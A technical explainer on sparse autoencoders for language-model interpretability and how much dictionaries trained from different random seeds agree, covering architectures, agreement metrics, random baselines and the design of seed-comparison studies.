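# How architecture, sparsity, width and training length affect whether sparse autoencoders agree across random seeds

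## What a sparse autoencoder is and what a random seed changes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those activations into parts that a person can interpret. Training starts from random numbers. Two SAEs trained on the same activations with the same settings, but with different random numbers, can end up with partly different sets of parts. How much the two sets overlap depends on choices such as the size of the SAE and the way it enforces sparsity.

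### From neurons to dictionaries

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use as a test bed, this vector has 768 entries. Most SAE work concerns activations from the residual stream, a running sum to which every layer adds its output, or from the output of the MLP, the feed-forward block inside each layer.

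Interpreting an activation one entry, or neuron, at a time works badly because many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition. A space with 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but for many more that are nearly perpendicular. A model that gives each concept its own direction can therefore store more concepts than it has dimensions, as long as only a few are present at once. Each neuron then helps represent many concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still counts superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, since neurons can come to respond to mixed concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. SAEs do not strictly depend on the hypothesis, because a sparse and faithful decomposition would be useful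 either way.

An SAE rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of a few vectors from a long learned list. With $m$ hidden units it computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, d_i .$$

The first equation, the encoder, takes the dot product of $x$ with each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, adds a bias, and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets most of the results to zero. The second, the decoder, adds up the columns $d_i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, each weighted by its coefficient $z_i$. A latent is one hidden unit together with its encoder vector and its decoder vector $d_i$, and the dictionary is the set of all decoder vectors. The word "feature" is best kept for the underlying concept that a latent may or may not capture. Older sparse coding methods solved a separate optimisation problem to find $z$ for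 each input, whereas the encoder predicts $z$ in one step, which makes the approach practical on billions of tokens.

Training minimises a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. $S$ penalises solutions with many active latents, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is an optional term used mainly to revive latents that have stopped activating. For a dictionary of fixed size, reducing the number of active latents generally makes the reconstruction worse, so there is a trade-off between the first two terms.

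### Ways of imposing sparsity

Ideally, the penalty would be the number of non-zero entries in $z$, but that number changes only in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. The standard SAEs of 2023 instead use the L1-penalised ReLU design, in which $\sigma$ is the ReLU function (negative values become zero) and $S(z)$ is the sum of the latent activations.

The L1 penalty has two known defects. First, training could make the penalty arbitrarily small without making the activations sparser, by shrinking the encoder and enlarging the decoder to match. The usual fix is to hold every decoder vector at length one. Second, the penalty causes shrinkage, meaning that it pushes activations below their true values. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimal example with one latent, a true value of 1, and $\lambda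 = 1$. The loss $(1-z)^2 + z$ is smallest at $z = 1/2$, so the latent's activation is half the true value even though the SAE could reconstruct the input perfectly.

Their Gated SAE splits the encoder into two paths. One selects which latents are active, and the other estimates how strongly they activate. The L1 penalty applies only to the first path. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes the JumpReLU SAE, which gives each latent a learned threshold. Activations below the threshold become zero, and those above it pass through unchanged. The JumpReLU penalty is the number of active latents, and a substitute gradient near the threshold makes training possible.

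TopK SAEs drop the sparsity penalty. The encoder keeps the $k$ largest latent activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, so the trainer chooses the sparsity directly instead of tuning $\lambda$ to reach it. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) applied this older idea to language models. It also identified a weakness: every token gets exactly $k$ latents, regardless of how much there is to describe. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) lets the number vary by token by keeping the $n \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ tokens. In one such SAE, some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. After training, a fixed global threshold replaces the batch rule, so a token's active latents no longer depend on the other tokens in the batch.

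Two other designs nest one SAE inside another. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) introduced HierarchicalTopK, which trains a single dictionary to reconstruct well at every number of active latents up to a budget $K$. The Matryoshka SAE of *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. The first $m_1$ latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, as must the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full set, and the loss sums these reconstruction errors.

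### Size, quality and dead latents

The width of an SAE is its number of latents, $m$. The expansion factor is the width divided by the number of entries in the activation, so a width of 24,576 on GPT-2 small gives an expansion factor of 32. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. In a TopK SAE, $k$ sets L0 directly, while $\lambda$ controls it only indirectly in an L1-penalised or JumpReLU SAE.

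Explained variance measures the quality of the reconstruction:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|_2^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. An SAE that always returned the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Some papers give the fraction on the right instead, under the name normalised mean squared error. A high score does not guarantee an interesting dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with $k = 1$ could reconstruct everything by scattering latents densely through the space, and nobody would learn anything from it.

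Dead latents, which never or almost never activate, take up part of an SAE's width. In a TopK SAE, only the latents selected on a token receive a gradient from the reconstruction error, so that gradient can't revive a latent that is never selected. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead when they took no countermeasures, and they cite an Anthropic SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive.

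To reduce the number of dead latents, they initialized each latent's encoder vector parallel to its decoder vector and added an auxiliary loss. To compute this loss, they take the error $e = x - \hat{x}$ left by the active latents and reconstruct it as $\hat{e}$ using the dead latents with the largest activations (typically 512 of them). They then add $\|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2$ to the training loss with a small weight, typically 1/32. This gives those dead latents a gradient towards reconstructing what the active latents miss. With both changes, only 7% of the latents were dead in a 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4.

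Dead-latent rates are hard to compare across papers because the cutoffs differ. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without an activation. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) uses a cutoff of 20 batches, which is about 160,000 tokens in its setup.

### What the seed changes

The seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, the most important of which is the initial weights. In the recipe of Gao and colleagues, each decoder vector starts as a direction drawn uniformly at random, and the initial encoder vector is derived from it. A new seed therefore gives the latents different starting directions in activation space. It may also change the order of the training data, which mixes the effects of data order with those of the initial weights. In several studies, including Paulo and Belrose's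 *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2026) and the work of Gerasimov and colleagues, every SAE was trained on the same tokens in the same order, so the reported differences come from the initial weights alone.

SAEs trained from the same seed can match better than they would with different seeds. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope is a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, and other researchers had reported success in matching its latents between neighbouring layers. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in the collection used the same seed, and they think the good matches probably depend on that.

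Some of the difference between two runs is trivial. Latents have no inherent order. If $P$ is a matrix that shuffles the latents, replacing $W_{\text{enc}}$ by $P\,W_{\text{enc}}$, $b_{\text{enc}}$ by $P\,b_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ by $W_{\text{dec}}P^{\top}$ reorders the activations $z$ but leaves $\hat{x}$ unchanged, because the decoder undoes the shuffle. An SAE with $m$ latents thus has $m!$ orderings of its weights that compute the same function. (Shuffling the latents of a Matryoshka SAE also preserves the function, but not the training loss, which depends on which latents come first.) In ReLU networks, one can also scale up a latent's encoder and scale down its decoder to compensate, but the unit-length rule for decoder vectors prevents this. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines agreement between two runs as having the same dictionary up to reordering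 and scaling. Any comparison of two runs has to pair up their latents first.

The rest of the difference is real, and it is possible because the loss is not convex. If the loss were convex, averaging two equally good sets of weights would give a set at least as good as either. But averaging the weights of a trained SAE with those of a copy that has two latents swapped gives both latents the same encoder and decoder vectors. They can then no longer represent their two features separately, so the reconstruction generally gets worse. The loss therefore has many separate minima, and which one gradient descent reaches depends on the initial weights.

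Different seeds can lead to minima that are not just reorderings of one dictionary, because training amplifies small differences in where latents start. A latent that happens to start near some direction is active on the tokens where that direction matters, receives their gradients and moves closer, which leaves less error there for other latents to reduce. With another seed, a different latent may learn the direction, which is harmless, but two latents may instead split those tokens in another way, or no latent may learn the direction at all. This is only a sketch of how runs can diverge, and it does not predict by how much. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to nonconvexity, but they say one might have expected different optima to overlap more than theirs did.

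### How large the problem is, and for whom

For their headline result, Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 131,000 latents each on the output of one feed-forward block in Llama 3 8B, Meta's open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. Only the seed differed, yet just 30% of the features appeared in both SAEs. They counted a feature as shared only if its two latents were each other's match by encoder and by decoder, with high similarity in both. By that criterion, about 90,000 latents in each SAE had no counterpart in the other. The 30% figure is for one configuration of one SAE design, and smaller models and smaller SAEs gave more overlap.

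Some unmatched latents have clear interpretations. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation for each latent of two SAEs on Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, and then tested whether a language model could use the explanation to pick out the texts that activate the latent. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865, where guessing would score 0.5. The latent assigned to it in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of 0.10 and a vague explanation that scored 0.56. Paulo and Belrose chose this pair for its contrast, but it shows that a clear, well-explained latent can be missing from another run, so someone who labels the latents of only one SAE could miss it without knowing.

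Labelling latents takes a lot of work, and Song and colleagues stress that this work is wasted if latents do not carry over, because interpretation must start again with every new SAE. The same problem affects anyone who hopes to use a dictionary as an inventory, for instance to check that a model has no representation of some dangerous concept. A latent missing from one run is weak evidence that the concept is missing from the model. Barez and colleagues also warn that a difference between two SAE designs means little when it is smaller than the difference between two seeds of the same design, and that few published comparisons have checked this rigorously.

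It is less clear how much instability across seeds harms steering, which means adding a latent's decoder vector to the model's activations to push its output towards a concept. Song and colleagues argue that steering and unlearning both assume a well-defined target, and that unstable latents undermine them. But researchers can test a steering vector directly by its effect on the output, and a vector that works still works if another seed fails to find it. Instability does weaken the stronger claim that this vector is the model's own representation of the concept.

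Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of cutting up the activation space and not a list of the features the model truly uses. Song and colleagues accept that runs often disagree but think the pessimism premature, because in their experiments suitable choices of architecture and training brought agreement up considerably. That makes it a question about settings. Once the model, the layer and the site are fixed, the trainer chooses:

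- the activation function and any penalty or constraint that goes with it
- the number of active latents, through $k$ or $\lambda$
- the width
- the learning rate and the batch size
- the number of training tokens
- the initialisation scheme and the treatment of dead latents

Width and training length vary widely between papers. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs with 3,072 to 24,576 latents on GPT-2 small, with $k$ between 16 and 64, for a billion tokens each. The largest SAE of Gao and colleagues had 16 million latents and trained for 40 billion tokens. Gao and colleagues also found that a wider SAE needs a lower learning rate and more tokens to converge, so an experiment that changes only the width may also change how close each SAE comes to convergence.

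## How to measure agreement between two runs

To compare two runs, researchers pair up their latents, measure the similarity within each pair, and combine those similarities into a score. Methods vary so much between studies that the same SAEs can appear to share nearly half their latents by one score and under 2% by another.

### Pairing the latents

The standard procedure compares decoder vectors:

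1. Rescale every decoder vector in both SAEs to length one, so that only its direction counts.
2. Compute the cosine similarity $C_{ij} = d_i^\top d'_j$ between every latent $i$ of run A and every latent $j$ of run B. A value of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means perpendicular directions.
3. Choose a partner in run B for each latent of run A.
4. Summarise the similarities of the pairs.

The matrix in step 2 contains 268 million cosines for two SAEs with 16,384 latents each, which take up about a gigabyte, and 17 billion for two with 131,072 latents each.

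For step 3, the Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Its running time grows with the cube of the width. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026, conference version) reports that one comparison at width 65,536 took a few hours on a multi-core processor. A faster rule pairs each latent with its nearest neighbour, the latent in the other run with the highest cosine similarity to it. Under this rule, several latents in run A can have the same partner, and the result can change if A and B swap roles.

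### Turning the pairs into a score

The pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC) of Song and colleagues is the average similarity under the best one-to-one pairing $\pi$:

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{m}\,\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left|\, d_i^\top d'_{\pi(i)} \right| .$$

The absolute value treats a vector and its opposite as the same direction. This makes sense in dictionary learning generally, where coefficients can be negative, but less so for SAEs. Their latent activations are normally non-negative, so a latent that adds $-d$ cannot replace one that adds $d$. Paulo and Belrose keep the sign, as do Gerasimov and colleagues.

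Mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS) averages over nearest neighbours instead:

$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{j}\; d_i^\top d'_j .$$

This older score is still in use, for example in *Aligned Training* (2026), which calls it "mean min cosine similarity". A latent's nearest neighbour is at least as similar to it as its one-to-one partner, so MMCS is never lower than the average similarity under one-to-one pairing when both use the same signed cosines.

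Both scores look only at decoder vectors, which determine what a latent adds to the reconstruction. The encoder vector, which largely determines when the latent activates, can drift away from the decoder vector during training. Paulo and Belrose therefore run the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the decoder vectors and once on the encoder vectors, and count a latent as shared only if it passes three tests:

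$$\text{shared fraction} = \frac{1}{m}\,\#\left\{\, i \;:\; \pi_{\text{dec}}(i) = \pi_{\text{enc}}(i),\;\; C^{\text{dec}}_{i,\pi(i)} \ge 0.7,\;\; C^{\text{enc}}_{i,\pi(i)} \ge 0.7 \right\} .$$

The reappearance probability of Gerasimov and colleagues belongs to a single latent. They pick one run as the anchor, train $N$ further SAEs with other seeds, and count how many of them contain a latent close to latent $i$ of the anchor:

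$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\, \max_j\; d_i^\top d^{(k)}_j \ge 0.7 \right] .$$

A latent is stable if $\hat{p}_i \ge 0.95$ and unstable if $\hat{p}_i \le 0.05$. With one other run, the estimate can only be 0 or 1, so the method needs many runs. The main experiment used 95 runs besides the anchor.

### A worked example

Suppose two SAEs have four latents each, and the Hungarian algorithm matches them into pairs with cosine similarities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.37. For another two SAEs, all four pairs have a cosine similarity of 0.80.

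| | First two SAEs | Second two SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Matched cosines | 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.37 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 |
| Mean (PW-MCC) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Share at or above 0.7 | 75% | 100% |
| Share at or above 0.85 | 75% | 0% |

PW-MCC does not distinguish the two cases, although in one a latent is missing and in the other every latent has a rough counterpart. The share of latents above a threshold does distinguish them, but which comparison looks better depends on the threshold. The share also does not reflect how far below the threshold a cosine falls, so the first column would still be 75% if the last cosine were 0.69.

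MMCS can stay high even when a latent has no counterpart in the other run. If the fourth latent of run A has a cosine of 0.85 with the third latent's partner, the nearest-neighbour rule can use that partner twice, whereas the Hungarian algorithm cannot. MMCS from A to B is then (0.98 + 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.85)/4 = 0.92, though from B to A it may still be 0.80. The shared fraction also depends on the encoder vectors. If those of the second pair had a cosine of only 0.60, the shared fraction would drop from 75% to 50%, while PW-MCC and MMCS would not change.

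Two of the best-known numbers in this literature are therefore not directly comparable. Song and colleagues obtained a PW-MCC of about 0.80, and Paulo and Belrose obtained a shared fraction of 42%, both for TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M. When the mean similarity is 0.80, the fraction of pairs above 0.7 can be anywhere from about a third to all of them. It is about a third if those pairs match perfectly and the rest fall just below 0.7. The encoder tests can lower the shared fraction further.

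But some of the gap is probably real. Paulo and Belrose found an average similarity of 0.72 for latents whose encoder and decoder matchings agree, and 0.33 for the rest. The average over all latents is between those figures, so it is below 0.80. Their SAEs also had twice the width (32,768 latents instead of 16,384), used the output of a feed-forward block instead of the residual stream, and trained on 8 billion tokens instead of 500 million.

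### What the similarities look like in real SAEs

Real matched cosines look more like the first column of the example than the second. Paulo and Belrose found two clusters, one of close matches and one of pairs with little in common. Where the encoder and decoder matchings gave different partners, both similarities were usually low. Gerasimov and colleagues saw the same split across 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small. Many latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and the average reappearance probability was about 0.75. They labeled 52% of latents in this setup stable and 10% unstable, which left 38% with neither label.

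For a TopK SAE on Pythia 160M, Song and colleagues sorted the matched pairs into groups by cosine similarity. They had a language model explain each latent, then for 20 pairs in each group asked a language model to rate how similar the two explanations were, from 1 to 10.

| Cosine similarity | Pairs | Similarity of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 to 1.00 | 13,640 | 8.3 |
| 0.34 to 0.58 | 1,423 | 4.1 |
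| 0.20 to 0.34 | 975 | 3.3 |
| 0.11 to 0.20 | 311 | 2.2 |
| 0.07 to 0.11 | 34 | 1.7 |

About 83% of the pairs fall in the top group, the only one where the explanations mostly agree. Agreement also depends on how often a latent activates, which the average doesn't show. Pairs active fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had a mean cosine of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the 33 most active pairs. An overall PW-MCC of 0.80 is therefore of little use to someone interested in a rare concept.

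### How much the matching rule and the threshold matter

In ordinary TopK SAEs, the matching rule has very little effect on measured agreement. When Gerasimov and colleagues replaced nearest-neighbour matching with Hungarian matching, the overlap between the two sets of matched latents (the number in both sets divided by the number in either) was 0.978. Paulo and Belrose found that the fraction of shared latents was essentially unchanged when they switched to nearest neighbours. Most latents get the same similarity under both rules, except those whose nearest neighbour is already matched to another latent.

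Both rules can give misleading scores when a dictionary contains near-copies of the same vector. One-to-one matching does not fix this, because copies in one run can pair with copies in the other. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using a method that replaces the encoder with a separate optimisation for each input. On CLIP, an image model, a stripped-down version of the method produced dictionaries in which only a quarter of the vectors were usable and the rest were duplicates. The Hungarian-matched decoder similarity across seeds was 0.84. The full method removed all but about one duplicate, and the similarity fell to 0.78. The better dictionary had the lower score, so a high PW-MCC should be reported with a count of duplicates.

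Adding the encoder tests can affect the score far more than the matching rule does. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) reports several scores for the same SAEs, trained on images of handwritten digits. In one configuration, 48.3% of latents had a nearest neighbour with decoder similarity above 0.7, but only 1.7% met the shared-fraction criterion. Either the encoders agreed much less than the decoders, or many latents had the same nearest neighbour. The score also depends on the denominator. In a configuration with a penalty on the weights, 12.5% of all latents were shared, compared with 22.5% of live latents, which the paper defines by the similarity between a latent's own encoder and decoder vectors.

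*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the shared fraction depends on the threshold. The paper compares SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens of Gemma 2 2B activations, the encoder and decoder matchings chose the same partner for 66.6% of latents. The average cosine between matched decoder vectors was 0.454, and only 2.2% of latents had cosines above 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder.

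Agreement on a partner is weak evidence that two latents represent the same concept. In one ReLU SAE example from Ghosh and colleagues, where the similarity was between 0.4 and 0.6, one latent responded to medical words and its agreed partner to mathematical expressions and code. Ghosh and colleagues also varied the data, so their comparisons don't isolate the effect of the seed. Two of the three example pairs have the same index in both SAEs, which suggests that the runs started from the same weights. Runs with different seeds might agree less.

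A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so the usual threshold is not especially strict. The main argument for it is that if the similarities form two clusters, a threshold between them misclassifies few pairs. Paulo and Belrose's examples fit this. In a pair with similarity 0.75, both latents responded to percent signs. In a pair with similarity 0.44, one responded to abbreviations of places and institutions in legal citations, and the other to punctuation. But Paulo and Belrose chose pairs below 0.7 for contrast and pairs above it for good explanations on both sides, which exaggerates the difference between the two groups.

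Changing the threshold can change the percentage of latents that match without changing how configurations rank. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their analysis over a range of thresholds. A higher threshold lowered the stable fraction and raised the unstable fraction for every SAE design, but the order of the designs stayed the same. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia 70M and replaced the 0.7 threshold with one fitted to each value of $k$, based on how similar latents are to randomly chosen others. At $k = 256$, the share of matched latents rose from 1.0–4.4% to 12.6–15%, still far below the 65.7–83.5% they found at $k = 64$ and $k = 128$.

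### What chance alone would give

Two unrelated dictionaries would still have an MMCS above zero, because each latent has thousands of candidate partners and the closest will be somewhat similar by chance.

To see how similar, take a fixed unit vector and a random one, drawn uniformly from all directions in $d$ dimensions. Their cosine averages zero, since a direction and its opposite are equally likely. The average of its square is $1/d$, because the $d$ squared coordinates of a unit vector sum to one and all directions are equivalent. For large $d$, the cosine is close to normally distributed, so the probability that it exceeds $t$ is roughly $e^{-dt^2/2}$, leaving out a slowly varying factor. Among $n$ random vectors, about $n\,e^{-dt^2/2}$ will exceed $t$. The largest cosine lies near the point where that number falls to one:

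$$n\, e^{-d t^2/2} = 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t = \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{d}} .$$

For GPT-2 small or Pythia 160M, $d = 768$. With $n = 16{,}384$ latents, $\ln n \approx 9.70$ and $t \approx \sqrt{19.4/768} \approx 0.16$. The omitted factor makes this slightly too high, and a finer calculation gives about 0.14. The mean absolute cosine between two random vectors is much smaller, at $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$, or 0.03 here. Jedryszek and Crook use that smaller baseline to judge how close to perpendicular the vectors within one dictionary are, but it would be the wrong baseline for best matches.

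The structure of a trained dictionary does not raise the baseline. *Rank-Extreme Association of Gaussian Vectors and Low-Rank Detection* (2013) proves that for any $n$ directions, however they are arranged, the largest absolute cosine with a uniformly random direction is, with high probability, at most about $\sqrt{1 - n^{-2/(d-1)}}$. This bound is again 0.16 for the numbers above, and it reduces to $\sqrt{2\ln n/d}$ when $d$ is much larger than $\ln n$. Clustered vectors cover less of the space, so clustering can only make a chance match less likely.

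By the same reasoning, the most similar of all 268 million pairs between two random dictionaries of this size would reach only about 0.22, so a match at 0.7 is practically impossible between random dictionaries. (*Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) derives the limiting distributions of such extreme angles within one random set.) Lim and colleagues confirmed this with a trained dictionary. No pair reached 0.7 after they randomly rotated one of the two dictionaries, which keeps its internal geometry but destroys any correspondence with the other. The shared fraction and the reappearance probability therefore have a baseline of essentially zero, while the baselines of MMCS and PW-MCC are well above zero.

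The random baseline also depends on $d$, so the average MMCS expected by chance differs between models. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu derives the baseline from the order statistics of random unit vectors and matches simulations to within 0.03% for $d$ between 128 and 1,024. In a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113, with $d = 128$, TopK SAEs levelled off at an MMCS of 0.73, or 2.44 times the random baseline, which puts the baseline at about 0.30. An MMCS of 0.30 would therefore be no better than chance in that model but about twice chance in GPT-2 small.

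One-to-one matching has a slightly lower baseline because each feature can be matched only once. The simplest way to estimate this baseline is by simulation. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to neural networks that solve differential equations, runs the Hungarian algorithm on two random Gaussian dictionaries of the same size and reports the result as a reference.

This comparison can reveal failures that reconstruction error misses. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* describes SAEs trained with limited compute whose reconstruction appeared to have converged while their decoder similarity across seeds was within 1.5% of the random baseline. But beating the baseline is not enough to show that paired features have similar explanations. In Song and colleagues' table, which comes from SAEs with exactly these dimensions, at most the 345 pairs below 0.20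 look like chance pairings. The next 975 are clearly above chance, yet their explanations have little in common.

The random baseline is best read as a floor, partly because it assumes directions spread evenly over the whole space, whereas model activations are concentrated in some directions. If both dictionaries used only the same 50 of 768 dimensions, the formula above would give 0.57 for unrelated vectors. An SAE trained on a randomly initialised model is a stricter control, because it goes through the same training procedure. When Gerasimov and colleagues did this with GPT-2, the stable fraction collapsed over a wide range of thresholds, whereas SAEs on the trained model kept a large stable group.

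Training tricks can also inflate MMCS. When Liu reset dead latents during training, MMCS jumped to 0.888 at the tenth epoch, then fell below the level it reached without resetting. Measuring at the tenth epoch would have overstated how much the SAEs had learned in common.

### Do matched latents activate on the same tokens?

A cosine between decoder vectors is indirect evidence about what two latents respond to. A more direct check runs both SAEs on the same held-out text and computes, for each matched pair, the correlation between their activations over tokens $t$:

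$$r_i = \operatorname{corr}_t\!\left( z_i(t),\; z'_{\pi(i)}(t) \right) .$$

Lim and colleagues measured correlations between matched latents in TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia 70M, using 1.31 million tokens. They took the latents whose best match passed 0.7 in both of the other seeds. The median correlation with the best match was 0.90 at both $k = 64$ and $k = 128$. They then replaced the best match with three alternatives: the second-best match in the other run, the latent's nearest neighbour in its own dictionary, and a random latent that activates equally often. None of these had a median correlation above 0.03.

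The controls test whether a latent in a crowded part of the dictionary might pass 0.7 by matching a nearby direction instead of its true counterpart. If that happened often, correlations should be lowest where latents are most crowded. They were highest there, with a median at $k = 64$ of 0.95 in the most crowded tenth and 0.87 in the most isolated tenth. A decoder match is therefore good evidence of matching behaviour for latents that pass the threshold in every run. The test covered only those latents, so it did not measure how many pairs below 0.7 also activate together.

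SAE designs can rank differently on decoder agreement and activation agreement. Choi and colleagues measured both on two vision models and two language models, at three widths and three sparsity levels. (They abbreviate the average activation correlation as MCC, which is easy to confuse with the decoder-based PW-MCC.) One of their baselines, MP-SAE, chooses latents one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left over. Its decoder similarity was comparable to the best in the study, but its activation correlation was much lower. L1-penalised ReLU and TopK SAEs had higher activation correlation than other baselines but lower decoder similarity. Pairing latents by where they activate, instead of by decoder vector, did not change the ranking.

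Two latents with similar decoder vectors can activate differently because activations depend on the encoder and, in TopK-style designs, on which other latents compete to be active. In synthetic data with known features, Choi and colleagues found that agreement between seeds correlated with recovery of the true features at 0.99 for activations and 0.90 for decoder vectors. Comparing activations also takes little compute once the latents are paired, since it needs one pass over some text and no further training.

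Even a correlation of 0.90 shows only that two latents respond to the same inputs. Lim and colleagues point out that the latents could still play different causal roles in the model's computation. Testing this would require an intervention, such as removing each latent's contribution in turn and comparing the effects on the model's output.

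## Planning the runs and choosing the number of seeds

Two runs isolate the effect of the seed only if they share the same model, layer, training tokens and every SAE setting. Papers differ on whether a new seed changes only the initial weights or also the order of the training data.

### Initial weights and data order

Most of the evidence on architecture, sparsity, width and training length comes from four studies in which only the initial weights differ between seeds. Three of the papers state this. For the fourth, by Song and colleagues, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) checked the code in *Ablating Archetypes*. The code sets the global random state once, before any SAE trains, and the data buffer draws its batches from that state. Each SAE then gets its own seed for its weights, so all the SAEs see the same batches in the same order.

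Other papers vary both at once. *SALVE* (2025), which presents a method for editing neural networks through SAE latents, trained ten autoencoders with different initial weights and data shuffling. Each learned a distinct set of latents, but this design can't separate the effect of the initial weights from that of the shuffling.

Lim and colleagues think that a shared data order probably makes their runs easier to match. In their runs on four models, the average cosine similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour in another run was 0.75 to 0.80, but they did not test whether it would stay that high if the runs saw the data in different orders. Their explanation is plausible because latents change most early in training, and if two runs see the same batches at that stage, the same concepts influence their latents at the same time. Published figures may therefore overstate how well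 an SAE would agree with one that another team trained on its own shuffle of the same text.

Four runs, with two sets of initial weights each trained on two data orders, would give a first estimate of the size of this effect. If pairs that differ in both initial weights and data order agree as much as pairs that differ only in initial weights, sharing the order is harmless. Sharing it also saves compute, because the language model can compute each batch of activations once for all the SAEs.

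### Runs that start from the same weights

Shared initial weights are a bigger problem, because the two dictionaries match perfectly before training begins. High agreement at the end may then only mean that training did not make them diverge. The Gemma Scope SAEs have this problem because they all started from one seed. Latent 500 in one SAE starts in the same direction as latent 500 in another of the same width, so both may learn the same nearby feature, even if an SAE with different initial weights would have missed it.

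Brzozowski and Chung measured how much sharing initial decoder vectors inflates agreement between runs. For TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M, the average matched cosine after training was 0.80 when each run started from its own random decoder vectors and 0.89 when both started from the same ones. On DINOv2, an image model, the same change raised it from 0.57 to 0.93. The shared vectors were the centres of clusters in the activations, so part of the increase may come from starting in dense regions rather than from sharing the start. Clustering the activations separately for each run would have distinguished the two effects.

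Brzozowski and Chung tested the archetypal SAE, which builds each decoder vector as a weighted average of fixed cluster centres and had a reputation for stability. In the original experiments, every run started from the same centres. Brzozowski and Chung gave the runs different starting decoders and trained them for 50 million tokens. MMCS, the average similarity between each decoder vector and its nearest neighbour in the other run, rose from about 0.12 to 0.65, while ordinary TopK SAEs reached 0.83.

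They recommend plotting agreement from the first training step. Agreement starts near chance and rises for independently initialized runs, but starts at 1 for runs that share an initialization.

A simple way to check whether finished SAEs shared their initial weights is to count the matched latents that have the same index in both runs. In most designs the latents have no inherent order, so in independent runs the partner of latent $i$ is equally likely to have any of the $m$ indices. The expected number of same-index pairs in the whole dictionary is therefore $m \times 1/m = 1$. Hundreds of such pairs would show that the runs shared their initial weights. Ghosh and colleagues give three example pairs, and two of them have matching indices. This is already strong evidence of shared initial weights, because at a width of 16,384 the odds of it happening by chance are about one in 90 million.

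### The designs of the four main studies

| Study | Activations | Width | Tokens | Runs | What counts as agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, output of the layer-6 MLP | 32,768 | 8 billion | 9 | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia 160M, residual stream, layer 8 | 16,384 | 500 million | 3 | Average matched cosine (PW-MCC) |
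| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 small, residual stream, layer 7 | 16,384 | 1 billion | 96 | Decoder cosine of at least 0.7 in at least 95% of the other runs |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M, residual stream, layer 3 | 8,192 | 1 billion | 3 | Decoder cosine of at least 0.7 in both other runs |

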